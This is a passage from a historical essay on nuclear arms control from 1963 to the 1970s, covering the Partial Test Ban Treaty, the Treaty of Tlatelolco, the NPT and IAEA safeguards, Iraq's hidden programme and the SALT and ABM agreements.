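On 10 June Kennedy called for easing the Cold War in a speech at American University. He announced new talks in Moscow and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev praised the speech highly, and on 2 July, in East Berlin, he publicly offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

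Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, who had been ambassador to Moscow during the war, and Harold Macmillan sent Lord Hailsham. Khrushchev ruled out inspection at the first meeting, on 15 July, before anyone had argued for it. Harriman reported in *197. Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared Western assurances about espionage to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

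At the same meeting Khrushchev offered to let Western inspectors sit at railway junctions, ports, airfields and main roads in agreed zones to watch for troops massing for a surprise attack, if Soviet inspectors could do the same in the West. Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included, and Khrushchev said no. Like the Antarctic Treaty, this suggests that he objected more to foreign inspectors near his missiles than to having them on Soviet soil at all.

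Harriman had brought the draft of August 1962. The negotiators settled the main differences when the United States gave up a clause permitting peaceful nuclear explosions and the Soviet Union accepted a right of withdrawal in return. Gromyko wouldn't let the withdrawal clause mention nuclear explosions, possibly because that would have made the reference to China too plain. The three governments initialled the text on 25 July and signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and the treaty took effect on 10 October.

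### Did the crisis cause the test ban?

The argument that the crisis helped bring about the test ban rests mainly on timing. The Soviet Union rejected a partial test ban in August 1962, before the crisis, and accepted one eleven months later. As the crisis ended, both leaders wrote that they wanted progress on arms control, and Khrushchev's December letter shows that he was willing to make some concession to get it.

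The timing is a problem for this argument, however. Burr and Montford find that Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial test ban out of hand until late spring 1963, more than half a year after the crisis. If fear of war had been enough, he could have accepted the August 1962 draft that November.

The partial ban was also an old idea. Dwight Eisenhower proposed a version in April 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan did so again in September 1961. In November 1961 the Soviet Union offered a ban in the same three environments, monitored only by each country's own instruments, provided that underground tests also stopped while the parties worked out a control system. The United States and Britain refused because nobody could have checked the underground pause. The change in 1963 was therefore fairly narrow: Khrushchev stopped insisting on the pause.

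Public fear of fallout, which had been growing since the Castle Bravo test of 1954, made a ban on atmospheric tests attractive. Khrushchev told Harriman that the treaty would satisfy public opinion on contamination. But the fear was already strong in August 1962, when he rejected such a ban, so it can't explain the change by itself. A treaty would still have been much less likely without it.

The test programmes fit the timing better. In August 1962 both countries were in the middle of large atmospheric series, which they finished by the end of the year. The following July, Khrushchev remarked that there had been enough tests and continuing them was hardly necessary. But Kennedy had announced his moratorium that June partly because American officials expected another Soviet atmospheric series soon, while the United States would not be ready to test until the summer of 1964, according to the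 Office of the Historian's *220. Memorandum for the Record, August 21*.

China also mattered to both governments. Khrushchev's quarrel with Mao Zedong was close to an open break, and Chinese delegates were in Moscow for hostile talks that July. In a telegram quoted in the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*, Harriman theorised that Khrushchev wanted to gather as many signatures as possible and isolate China. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador at a reception that the treaty was a way to call Beijing to account when it tested its first bomb. Kennedy also hoped to restrain China, but Khrushchev ignored American hints about joint action against its nuclear programme.

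These causes are hard to separate because the crisis worsened the Sino-Soviet quarrel. Beijing accused Khrushchev of recklessness for sending the missiles and of surrender for removing them. The failure of talks on a comprehensive test ban also left the partial ban as the only treaty available. The crisis probably made both leaders more eager to sign something in 1963, but the finished test series and the break with China better explain why Khrushchev settled for a treaty he had rejected the year before. Once he had decided, diplomats needed only ten days because they already had the designs from 1959 to 1962.

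### What the treaty left alone

The treaty has no provision for inspection, so it did nothing to settle the dispute of the previous five years. It also barely slowed testing. The commonly used count, given below, includes underground explosions.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 18 | 6 |
| 1956 | 18 | 9 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959–1960 (moratorium) | 0 | 0 |
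| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 (treaty in force from October) | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 |
| 1966 | 48 | 18 |
| 1967 | 42 | 17 |

Testing fell far below its 1962 level, but 1962 was a record year in which both sides were catching up after the moratorium. The United States carried out 173 tests from 1964 to 1967, compared with 145 in the last four years before the moratorium. The Soviet Union carried out 58, compared with 65 in the earlier period. Underground testing cost more, but the extra cost seems to have deterred testing only slightly, if at all.

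The Joint Chiefs supported American ratification of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty on conditions that included an active programme of underground tests and better national monitoring. The government also kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric testing at short notice, which had cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by the time Congress ended the practice in 1993.

Even the ban on radioactive debris crossing borders was loosely observed. Underground explosions on both sides sometimes vented gas and particles that drifted abroad. The National Security Archive (2013) found that Washington and Moscow had an understanding that spared both of them public criticism over possible breaches. The ban had no inspectors or complaints procedure, so the two governments most likely to break it decided between themselves whether to make breaches public.

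France and China never signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Kennedy had hinted to Charles de Gaulle that American help might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle would not accept conditions on the use of his weapons. France later exploded about 50 devices in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests through 1980. The treaty thus failed to stop China, the country Washington most wanted to restrain, from becoming a nuclear power.

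The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did a good deal for public health. A tentative 2001 US government study linked fallout from 1950s tests to perhaps 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States alone. After 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union, which had produced most of the fallout, stopped testing above ground. Nobody needed inspectors to check this, because a large explosion in the air is very hard to hide.

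### Latin America accepts safeguards

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American states opened for signature in Mexico City on 14 February 1967, is the only agreement of these years that brought binding inspection. It forbids its parties to make, test or acquire nuclear weapons, or to let anyone else station them on their territory, as Cuba did in 1962. Article 13 requires each party to conclude an agreement with the IAEA placing its nuclear activities under safeguards, which IAEA membership alone had never required. The treaty also set up a regional agency and provided for special inspections if one party suspected another.

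The idea of limiting nuclear weapons in Latin America also predated the crisis. In 1958 Costa Rica suggested a regional arms limit that included nuclear weapons, and in September 1962, a month before Kennedy's announcement, Brazil proposed a nuclear-free zone at the United Nations. Other governments took up the idea quickly after the crisis. In April 1963 the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico declared their support, and the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the negotiations that followed.

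The crisis had shown these countries that a superpower's weapons on a neighbour's soil could make the whole region a target. They could also accept inspectors at little risk, because none of them had nuclear weapons, most had hardly any nuclear industry, and a list of their research reactors would have been little use to an attacker. In return they asked the nuclear powers to sign a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them. All five eventually signed, the Soviet Union last, in 1978. The protocol gave nobody the right to inspect the nuclear powers.

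The states with the most to inspect were the slowest to accept the treaty. Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, were not fully bound until 1994. Cuba, which objected to the American base at Guantánamo, ratified only in 2002.

### One crisis as evidence

The record of 1962 to 1967 suggests that a crisis can make governments more willing to agree, and that they will then probably adopt existing designs that require few concessions. But a crisis does not by itself remove obstacles to inspection. Inspection near Soviet missiles was as dangerous to Moscow in 1963 as in 1962, and perhaps more so.

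Even that claim rests on one case, in which several possible causes changed within the same few months. People who tried to draw lessons from the crisis at the time also lacked important facts. A Pentagon study reached the wrong conclusions because its writers did not know about the secret deal over the missiles in Turkey, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022).

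Other crises of the period had the opposite effect. The U-2 affair of May 1960 wrecked the summit at which a test ban had its best chance. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium and exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever tested. Counting these two with Cuba, the superpowers had three serious crises in three years, and only Cuba led to arms control. This may be because Cuba ended in a settlement that both leaders could defend, while Berlin was still in dispute when testing resumed.

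The crisis also encouraged the Soviet Union to build more weapons. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, reportedly told the American negotiator John McCloy soon afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. By later estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from about 3,300 warheads in 1962 to about 8,300 in 1967, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Some of these missiles were already in development in the spring of 1962, so the crisis did not start the build-up, but it made it much easier to justify in Moscow. The build-up may have done more for later agreements than the fear of October 1962 did, because a Soviet Union with a thousand missiles had less to lose if the Americans learned where some of them were.

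## 1961–1997: inspection for states without nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John Kennedy told a press conference that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He relied partly on a secret study by Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, which named eight countries that might get them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, notes in Asterisk magazine (2023) that most forecasters then thought the spread of the bomb was inevitable.

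The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was the main diplomatic response. Latin American governments had agreed in 1967 to open all their peaceful nuclear activities to the IAEA, and the NPT extended that duty to most of the world. Governments accepted it partly because negotiators kept the inspectors' routine access narrow. In 1991, Iraq turned out to have built a weapons programme that routine inspections did not cover.

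### From the Irish resolution to the joint drafts

Ireland was the first to raise the spread of nuclear weapons, and its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began proposing an agreement in 1958. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty in which the nuclear powers would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not make or acquire any. Both superpowers could vote for the resolution because it did not define handing over control.

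West Germany made the definition hard to settle. In 1954 it had promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, but it wanted a say over those that defended it. From 1960 American officials discussed a Multilateral Force, a fleet with nuclear missiles and mixed crews from several NATO countries. The Soviet government saw this as a way for West Germany to get nuclear weapons and would not sign a treaty that allowed the force.

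China's first test, in October 1964, strengthened the case in Washington for working with Moscow. A few weeks later President Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. In a secret report in January 1965, the committee warned that the spread of nuclear weapons would harm American security even if the new owners were friendly, and advised the United States to seek a treaty and press its allies much harder. Johnson did not adopt the advice at once, and historians disagree about how much the report changed his policy.

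The American draft of August 1965 still allowed for a jointly owned fleet, while the Soviet draft of September ruled out any access to nuclear weapons through an alliance. In a compromise late in 1966, the United States gave up the Multilateral Force and the Soviet Union stopped objecting to existing NATO arrangements. Under those arrangements, American weapons stayed in West Germany in American custody and the allies took part in planning. The final text, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, forbids the transfer of weapons or control over them "to any recipient whatsoever" but does not mention stationing or planning.

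In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Geneva, with Article III, on inspection, left blank. The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors in West Germany. West Germany and the other Euratom countries already inspected themselves and did not want a second inspectorate. The drafts of January 1968 included an Article III that let states conclude agreements with the IAEA "individually or together with other States". The Euratom countries could therefore negotiate as a group and keep their own inspectors, whose findings the IAEA would check.

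The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July and took effect on 5 March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it.

### What each side promised

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and five states meet that definition.

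| Article | Promise | Who makes it | Deadline or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others to get them | The five nuclear-weapon states | None |
| II | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons | All other parties | IAEA safeguards |
| III | To accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use | All other parties | Negotiations with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's start, and an agreement in force within 18 months after that |
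| III | To export nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without the weapons only under safeguards | All parties | None |
| IV | To share peaceful nuclear technology as fully as possible | All parties | None |
| V | To make any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available cheaply | All parties, in practice those with the explosives | None |
| VI | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament | All parties | None |

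The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets firm deadlines only for the states without nuclear weapons. Article VI commits the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament but not to reach a result, and nobody is responsible for judging whether they negotiate in good faith. Any amendment to the treaty needs the approval of all five.

The five were also exempt from compulsory inspection. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that foreign inspectors might steal commercial secrets and disrupt their plants, while American competitors faced no inspections. In December 1967 Johnson responded by offering to open American civil plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. France, the Soviet Union and China had made narrower offers by the end of the 1980s. These voluntary offers were meant to reassure competitors in the nuclear industry, and other governments learned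 nothing from them about the five arsenals.

Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a teaching site, traces part of the exchange to the view that a small number of nuclear weapons is enough to deter any enemy. If so, a state that renounced the bomb was giving up something valuable that it could have obtained, and it could reasonably expect technology, disarmament talks and the right to withdraw if it felt threatened in return. Article X grants that right, on three months' notice. A government more worried about the bomb's spread than about fairness would have preferred a treaty that was harder to leave.

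### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The treaty left the details of inspection to a committee in Vienna, which finished a model agreement in 1971. The text, published as the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), is the basis of what are now called comprehensive safeguards. Their purpose is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time for others to react, and to deter diversion by making early detection likely. The procedure resembles an audit:

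1. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants. It divides each plant into areas for which staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. Uranium mines and ore mills are exempt.
2. The plant's staff weigh, sample and analyse the material, and the state reports changes in stock within 30 days of the end of each month. Inspectors check the instruments, take duplicate samples and make measurements of their own.
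3. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras, if the state agrees. An intact seal spares them from measuring the contents again, and the recordings show whether anyone moved material between visits.
4. Inspectors compare the plant's books with the state's reports, and the stock with the books. They normally give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium and a week's notice at most others, and may make some visits unannounced.
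5. The staff take a physical inventory, and the agency calculates how much material is missing from the books.

The result of the last step is called material unaccounted for. It equals the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the measured closing stock. Suppose a plant starts the month with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 670 and ships 660. Its books should show 310 kilograms. If staff measure 304, 6 kilograms are unaccounted for. A shortfall need not mean theft. In 1994 the IAEA and Japan were trying to account for about 70 kilograms at a fuel plant in Tokai, and most of it turned out to be stuck inside the equipment.

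The IAEA calls the approximate amount of nuclear material needed for one bomb a "significant quantity". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, including an allowance for losses in manufacture. The agency's 2022 glossary defines highly enriched uranium as containing at least 20% uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium, which must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, the significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

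These are planning figures, and a skilled designer could build a weapon with less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium. He estimates that adopting that figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, and the IAEA is short of money.

The glossary gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium would take 7 to 10 days if already in metal form, one to three weeks if in pure compounds, and one to three months if in spent fuel. Low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. These estimates also affect how often inspectors visit.

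Accounting works well at an ordinary power reactor, where inspectors can count fuel assemblies, but much less well where plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid or passes between machines as powder. If a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of the Japanese plant at Rokkasho, and measurements are accurate to 1%, the annual balance is uncertain by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

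Inspectors could not raise the alarm over every gap of that size. If 80 kilograms is one standard deviation and they accept a false alarm one year in twenty, they should react only to gaps above about 130 kilograms. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 260 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs by the agency's measure.

Drawing up the balance every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. About 670 kilograms pass through in a month, so the error falls to 6.7 kilograms, and the same test would probably catch a theft of 22 kilograms. But the staff would have to measure everything inside the plant twelve times a year. A badly calibrated instrument might also hide the theft of a little each month, because an error that always runs in the same direction does not average out. At such plants the agency has to rely heavily on seals, cameras and inspectors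 who are present whenever the plant runs.

The model agreement limits how much inspection a state must accept. For a plant handling plutonium, the yearly maximum in person-days is 30 times the square root of the throughput in kilograms. At 8,000 kilograms, that comes to about 2,700 person-days, or nine inspectors working full time. For a reactor, the maximum is one-sixth of a person-year.

### Why governments accepted this much

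Many other clauses also protect the inspected state. As under the agency's 1961 rules, the state can reject individual inspectors and send officials to accompany those it accepts. It can have the agency examine sensitive design documents on the state's premises, so that no copy leaves the country. The agency may not pass on what it learns to other governments, except in limited reports to its own board. A state may even take nuclear material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as fuelling submarine reactors, for as long as that use lasts.

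An agency bound to secrecy is fairly close to the neutral inspector that would make a deal possible in Coe and Vaynman's model. Like the Latin American states in 1967, the states concerned had little to hide from an attacker. Their objections were mostly commercial, and negotiators could address those by restricting access.

The most important restriction was on where inspectors could go. Legally, safeguards covered all nuclear material in peaceful use anywhere in the country, declared or not. But on routine visits inspectors could enter only "strategic points" that the state and the agency had agreed on in advance. They could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if the state's information was inadequate, but the state had to agree. If it refused, the agency's Board of Governors could call on it to comply and report it to the Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett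 and colleagues, 2024) notes that the agency itself cannot impose penalties.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment and bomb design in other buildings of the same complex and at sites the inspectors had never heard of.

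Iraq's main enrichment method used large electromagnets to bend a beam of uranium ions, so that the lighter isotope landed in a separate collector. The Manhattan Project had enriched uranium this way, but the method used so much electricity that other countries had abandoned it, and hardly anyone was looking for it. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights than the NPT did. A defector told American officials about the magnets, and in June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from lorries carrying the magnets away.

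Iraq had also planned to use material that was under safeguards. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel of its research reactors. It hoped to finish before the inspectors noticed, but the war interrupted the work.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. "Nearly" may be too strong, because the IAEA later found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of its own weapon-usable material. But safeguards were not the reason for Iraq's slow progress. The accounts for the declared material were correct but did not reveal the much larger undeclared programme next door.

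The agency first tried to make better use of the powers it had. In 1992 its board reaffirmed the right to special inspections, and in February 1993 the agency demanded one in North Korea. Laboratory analysis had shown that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and US satellite photographs showed two sites that seemed to hold the waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency had detected the false declaration but could not force North Korea to allow the inspection.

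The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors more information and access before a dispute reached that point. A state that adopts it must declare its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is involved, its factories for centrifuge parts, and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also visit other places to resolve a question, and wipe surfaces to collect particles that reveal past enrichment or reprocessing. The state can still cover equipment or restrict inspectors' routes to protect secrets, provided the inspectors can answer their question another way.

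The larger change was that inspectors now tried to find out whether a state's declaration was complete, as well as whether it was correct. Baker explains that they depend for this on tips from national intelligence agencies as well as on their own analysis, and that the protocol makes it politically much easier to follow up a suspicion. Relying on tips gives the countries with the best satellites and spies more influence over where inspectors look.

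Baker finds no known major failure in a state that had both comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol. That record is encouraging, but it would not include a weapons programme that stayed secret. A government that plans to cheat can also decline the protocol or stop applying it, as Iran later did.

### Nine nuclear states

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that the treaty recognises, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Scheinman (2021) notes that the total was the same 30 years earlier, because South Africa gave up its weapons and North Korea built some. Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, only China and Israel had a bomb by 1973. India and South Africa built one later, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never did.

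The gap between the forecasts and the outcome overstates what policy achieved, because forecasters mostly assumed that a country able to make the bomb would do so. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation", but only a few had faced it. More than 30 states have since explored nuclear weapons, and many gave up early for reasons of their own, including cost.

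The NPT's direct effect is hard to isolate because states chose whether to join. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its six bombs. North Korea is the only country to have joined, left and built the bomb. One could reasonably argue that the treaty mostly recorded decisions governments had already made.

Alliances explain several of the most important cases better. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and both would have put it at risk by building a bomb. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while it was trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and it dropped the purchase after the United States threatened to reconsider the two countries' whole security relationship. It is less clear how much to credit the promise of protection and how much the American troops stationed in such countries, a question the historian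 Hal Brands raises in a review in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*.

Military threats have a mixed record. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting far more money and people into secret enrichment. Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007 seems to have ended that programme. Sanctions have also had mixed results in the hardest cases, though Robichaud thinks the prospect of sanctions has deterred other states.

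Export controls grew mainly out of India's 1974 nuclear test. That year the major suppliers agreed on a list of items they would sell only under safeguards, and they began meeting to set common rules for sensitive exports. The controls made it slower and more expensive for states to develop nuclear weapons, but they did not stop Pakistan, whose engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and bought parts from European firms.

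Sweden, a neutral state with a serious weapons research programme, is a good case for the treaty. It gave up the programme in the 1960s and signed the NPT in 1968. The treaty was at most one cause, because Swedish officers had begun to prefer spending the money on conventional forces. But a state in that position gains from knowing its neighbours are under inspection too. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or pressure. This is hard to test, because a government that obeys a norm behaves just like one that never wanted the weapon.

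### Fair bargain, discrimination or collusion

An account of the treaty by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), a research institute in Washington, stresses that the nuclear powers could not force other states to give up their right to build bombs, and those states could not force the nuclear powers to disarm. Rules could win general consent only if they served the interests of the states without nuclear weapons and tolerated the existing arsenals for the time being.

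India, which had argued against unequal inspection in the 1950s, rejected those rules as discriminatory. They barred new countries from getting the bomb but let the existing owners build as many as they liked. The cut-off date also meant that India could join only by disarming. When the Cold War ended, the superpowers still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. India, Israel and Pakistan have narrower agreements with the IAEA, and the agency's conclusions for 2024 under those agreements covered only the items under safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

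Yet most of the states on the weaker side of the bargain kept to it. The treaty's first term was 25 years, and in May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. In return, the states without nuclear weapons obtained further promises, including a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. They gave up the threat of letting the NPT lapse, their best means of holding the five to Article VI.

Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) combines the fair bargain with a harsher explanation, in which the superpowers run a cartel. Most states comply because they would rather go without the bomb than have it alongside their neighbours. A few want it anyway, and others may follow if they succeed, so the superpowers coerce those few. Neither superpower wants to do this alone, because it would carry the whole burden and strain its own alliances while its rival gained. Even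 together they could hardly coerce 25 countries, so the cartel depends on most states complying willingly.

Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers began colluding to limit proliferation after seeing how troublesome their allies France and China became once they had the bomb. They document this collusion in the negotiation of the NPT and test their predictions against data on how the superpowers treated states that refused to join the treaty or broke its rules. They infer that the regime reduced proliferation substantially, whereas earlier studies had found little effect.

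The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in the collection by Maddux and Macdonald, doubts the theory's explanation of the superpowers' motive. He argues that Moscow worried about West Germany far more than about China, and that the United States changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach it. In his view, the United States could risk sharing nuclear weapons with allies while it was safe from attack, but once it was vulnerable, it needed tight control over anything that might start a war. The long dispute over the Multilateral Force supports his claim about Moscow. His objection does little to weaken the rest of the theory, which requires the superpowers to have had a common interest but not any particular reason for it.

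American tolerance of some nuclear programmes is a bigger problem. The United States tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, and when it failed, it pressed them to keep their weapons hidden and untested. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it needed Pakistan's help, and Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, said Washington would "set that aside for the time being", referring to the dispute over Pakistan's nuclear programme. A cartel can still limit the number of nuclear states while making exceptions for useful partners, but those exceptions strengthen India's complaint.

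If Coe and Vaynman are right, the system also depends on the great powers continuing to cooperate. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that their rivalry is now eroding that cooperation, and Bell et al. (2023) expect the United States to have to "pay more" for each new non-proliferation deal. The number of nuclear states has not risen since North Korea's first test in 2006, so these remain forecasts, and forecasters in this field have usually been too pessimistic.

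## 1969–1994: limits and inspection between the superpowers

In November 1969, while other countries were joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki to negotiate over their own arsenals. The talks produced two agreements in May 1972, neither of which provided for inspectors. Inspectors did not reach missile bases until 1988, and the first missiles they counted were ones that both sides had agreed to destroy.

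### What had changed by 1969

In 1964 the United States had proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused the inspectors, and the freeze would also have left it far behind. Coe and Vaynman show that American officials feared inspection too, because an inspector examining re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might learn too much about American warheads. But the officials thought that without inspectors they could not tell whether Moscow was complying.

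By 1969 the Soviet Union had about 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles, and the United States had 1,054. Russian Life (2007), a magazine, notes that the United States had added none since 1967, while the Soviet Union was deploying some 200 a year. The Soviets were still behind in submarines and bombers, and the U.S. Department of Defense dates "rough strategic parity" only to the mid-1970s. But both countries now had missiles in hardened silos and on submarines at sea, so each could count on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack and had less to fear from a rival that knew where its silos were.

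Satellites could now do much of the inspectors' work. Coe and Vaynman consider this the main reason SALT succeeded where the freeze had failed. Their case is a little weaker than they suggest, because American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since August 1960, four years before the freeze proposal. The satellite pictures became sharper and more frequent during the 1960s, but the balance of forces changed in the same years, so the two causes are hard to separate.

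The negotiators' choice of what to limit is the clearest evidence that satellites mattered. SALT covered launchers, meaning silos and the launch tubes on submarines, whereas the freeze would have covered missiles, which a country can hide indoors. Satellites could spot launchers under construction because a silo takes many months to dig and doesn't move, and a missile submarine spends a long time in a known shipyard.

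### What the agreements of 1972 capped

The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the figures.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launch tubes allowed, if older launchers were scrapped | 710 | 950 |
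| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| Bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |

The Soviet Union thus kept about 650 more launchers than the United States. According to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, the United States could accept this because it was well ahead in bombers, weapons based near Soviet territory and missile warheads.

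The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited the interceptors each side could deploy to shoot down incoming warheads. If one side could stop most of a retaliatory attack, the other would have to build more missiles to keep its second strike. The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 launchers each, and the parties cut this to one site in 1974. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the treaty also banned the development, testing and deployment of mobile, sea-based, air-based and space-based systems.

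Each side used its own national technical means to check the other. Besides satellites, these included radars and ships that followed test flights, and antennas that picked up the data missiles transmitted to engineers. Article XII of the ABM Treaty, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, bars each party from interfering with the other's technical means or deliberately concealing things from them, and the Interim Agreement has the same rules. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, but after 1972 it would have broken a treaty by blinding an American satellite that was counting missile silos.

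Complaints went to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private and could not compel either government to act. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because one deep inside could help to guide interceptors. This one stood hundreds of kilometres from the border. The Soviet government maintained that it was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989, six years after the satellites found it.

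### The warheads that satellites could not count

A single missile can carry several warheads and send each to a different target, using multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). From above, a silo looks the same whether its missile carries one warhead or three, so a limit on warheads would have required inspectors.

The two sides had other reasons for leaving out MIRVs. By 1970 the United States had tested them successfully and was about to deploy them. That year it proposed a ban with on-site inspection, which Moscow was bound to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on making and deploying MIRVs that would have allowed tests, so that it could catch up. Nobody could have verified that ban. American notes written to defend the agreement, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), present the MIRV programme as a strength because it would roughly double the warheads on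 the Minuteman missiles, from about 1,100 to 2,100, while the agreement froze Soviet launchers.

The omission made the balance less stable. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all of them destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left, while the victim has 500. With three warheads on each missile, 667 missiles are enough to destroy all 1,000 silos, and the attacker keeps 333 missiles with about 1,000 warheads. The victim could still retaliate from submarines, but a government that relied mainly on silos, as the Soviet Union did, had reason to fear losing most of its force if it waited.

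The American lead did not last. The Soviet Union began putting several warheads on its own missiles in the mid-1970s, and because its missiles were larger, they could carry more warheads than American ones. By 1990 each side had over 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers.

### The search for advantage

Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims people bring to these negotiations. Some want to reduce arsenals and the influence of those who build them, some want to limit weapons that make a first strike tempting, and others want their own country to gain an advantage. Maurer argues that the ABM Treaty succeeded in Washington because people with different aims could support it.

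In March 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, proposed Safeguard, a system of twelve interceptor sites. He and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce defences the Soviets could not match. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to stop such defences because they would upset the balance. In August the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase of Safeguard, and the Vice President's vote saved it.

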